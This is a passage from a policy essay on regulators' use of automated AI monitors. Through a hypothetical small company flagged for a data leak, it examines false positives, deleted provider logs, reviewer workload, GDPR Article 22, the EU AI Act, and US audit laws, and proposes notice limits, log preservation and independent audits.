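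O'Keefe and Frazier would deny this protection to companies that mislead the tool. But a company can answer every question honestly and still design its product around the questions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Companies therefore have an incentive to meet the law's literal requirements while avoiding as much of its substance as they can. Cheaper compliance would weaken that incentive, but an approved automated test would also show companies exactly what they had to do to pass.

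Current tools seem far from the 1% limits. The system that Driouich and colleagues built to find gaps in AI Act compliance scored 0.83. If it did equally well on both parts of that score, it would miss 17% of the real gaps, and 17% of the gaps it reported would not be real.

### A flag with a deadline

In a hypothetical example, Farah runs a six-person company that sells landlords an AI agent for answering tenants' messages. The agent runs on a large model provider's servers. A regulator's AI monitor poses as a tenant and messages 2,000 such agents to check whether they leak personal data. It flags Farah's agent for giving out another tenant's phone number.

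The agent may have opened another tenant's file, or the model may have made up a number that looked real. A log of the files the agent opened would show which happened, but the provider holds it and deletes it after 30 days. The regulator sends its notice 20 days after the conversation and gives Farah 14 days to answer, so the provider deletes the log four days before her answer is due.

Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 agents leak data. The monitor catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, which is about 40, so 18 of its 58 flags, or 31%, are correct. A proper investigation takes ten hours, and the regulator has two reviewers with 30 hours a week each, so investigating all 58 cases would take them nearly ten weeks. If they have to decide every case in two weeks, they can spend about two hours on each, which is long enough to read the monitor's summary but probably not to get anything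 from the provider.

| Failure | How it could happen to Farah | Duty that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | The regulator treats the flag as proof of a leak | Check the flag against independent evidence before accusing anyone |
| Burden reversal | Farah can't produce the log, so the regulator finds against her | Prove the leak, and obtain the log from the provider |
| Nominal review | A reviewer with two hours approves the monitor's finding | Send only as many notices as reviewers can properly investigate |

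The 1988 computer-matching law already imposes a version of the first duty on US benefits agencies. The second duty would help Farah most, because a regulator with legal powers can order the provider to hand over its records, while Farah can only ask. Robodebt's department also had the power to demand records that welfare recipients could only request, and didn't use it. In Farah's case, the regulator could have protected the evidence by sending the provider one letter on the day of the flag.

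This problem will become more common as companies' agents deal with one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that such dealings can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. Blycha and colleagues add that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that ties every agent to a legally responsible person or company. This would help a regulator that didn't know whom to ask about a leak, but in Farah's case the regulator already knows whose agent it was and lacks a record of what the agent did.

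### Rights for people and duties to regulators

Most legal protection against automated decisions covers only individuals, so Farah's company can't use it. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by a machine if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

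European courts have made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. That year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud, and found the human involvement little more than symbolic. An AI provider that closes a European user's account because of a monitor's flag could face the same argument.

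Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, public benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

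Even after those dates, Article 14 would probably not help Farah. The Act's list of high-risk uses mostly covers decisions that affect people, and a monitor that checks companies for data leaks doesn't obviously belong on it. The Act also sets no limit on how many cases one overseer may handle. If Farah sold an agent that screened job applicants, she would have duties, including keeping its logs for at least six months. But that duty covers only logs under her control, so it would not apply to the log the provider deleted.

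Australia's reforms since Robodebt have mostly dealt with disclosure and appeals. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially help to make. This rule alone would have done little for Ben, since it would have told him that a program was involved without making anyone obtain his payslips. The tribunal that replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024 must publish decisions that reach significant conclusions of law, so someone in Ben's position could now find and cite an earlier claimant's victory. The government has also consulted on a general legal framework for automated decisions, which the Royal Commission recommended.

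The new US arrangements focus on outside auditors. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the audits start in January 2028 and apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

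One of California's two new AI auditing laws sets criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess AI systems. The other creates a state register of AI auditors by January 2029 and, from then on, bars unregistered people from conducting the audits it covers, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. Both laws define these audits as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. These could include an AI monitor, but an auditor who confirms that a company has one hasn't measured how much the monitor misses.

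Six leading companies have made faster but weaker commitments under a White House accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical controls in place a month later. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

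| Rule | Who has the duty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation that makes the decision | The affected person and data protection authorities |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The maker of a high-risk system | Regulators |
| Illinois audit law | Developers with revenue above $500 million | The state's Attorney General |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Nobody |

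Regulators and affected people need separate powers. Even if an auditor found that OpenAI's monitor complied with every state law, Elena, the developer whose security work it flagged as suspicious, would still have no way to learn why. An individual right, by contrast, can correct one decision but leave the system running.

### Limits, logs and audits of the monitor

A regulator can keep human review meaningful by limiting its accusations to the number its reviewers can investigate. In the invented example, the regulator would send 12 notices every two weeks instead of 58 at once. HMRC did something similar when it restarted its child benefit checks with 50 cases a week. A limit also gives the regulator a reason to reduce false positives, an incentive that Robodebt's department never had. With a precision of 31%, 12 investigations would find about four real leaks. If the regulator doubled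 the precision, the same reviewers would find about seven.

The drawback is that some real violations would continue for longer. At 12 notices every two weeks, a company that was leaking tenants' data might not receive one for more than two months. The regulator could reduce the harm by investigating the most serious flags first and ordering temporary fixes in urgent cases. It would also need to set a minimum time for each investigation, or managers could technically meet the limit by telling reviewers to work faster. It could plant test cases to see whether reviewers were actually checking the flags.

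Access to logs has fewer drawbacks. A regulator could order the provider to preserve the relevant records as soon as the monitor raised a flag, and start the accused company's deadline only when the company received them. The order should go directly to the provider, which may not want to help if the log shows its own model was at fault. Logs can contain private messages and trade secrets, so the regulator might have to remove some material before sharing the logs.

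Sometimes no log will exist because the provider agreed not to store the customer's data, and the regulator shouldn't treat the gap as proof of a leak. If the law required the company to keep the log, the regulator could penalise it for failing to do so, which is a separate and usually smaller offence. Farah would also need the regulator's own records, including the monitor's full conversation with her agent. Karanicolas argues that agencies should withhold information only when disclosure would clearly harm enforcement and that harm outweighs the public interest.

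The third proposal is an independent audit of the regulator's monitor. The new US laws on auditing AI companies don't provide for one. Karanicolas recommends auditing the tools that agencies have piloted and making sure that agencies are willing to retire any that fail. An auditor could test the regulator's monitor and reviewers with random samples and planted violations, as AI companies could test their own.

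Such an audit depends on the auditor's competence and honesty. BSA, a software industry group, opposed California's law on verification organisations partly because it saw no adequate safeguards for their competence and credibility. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects auditors to stay honest to protect their reputations, and points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. But by then, Enron's investors had already relied on that approval. A regulator could publish the auditor's opinion together with its test results, so that outsiders could find weak work sooner.

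The auditor would also have to return whenever the regulator changed its process. An auditor reviewing HMRC's child benefit pilot, for example, would have approved an early employment check that HMRC then moved to the end of the process.
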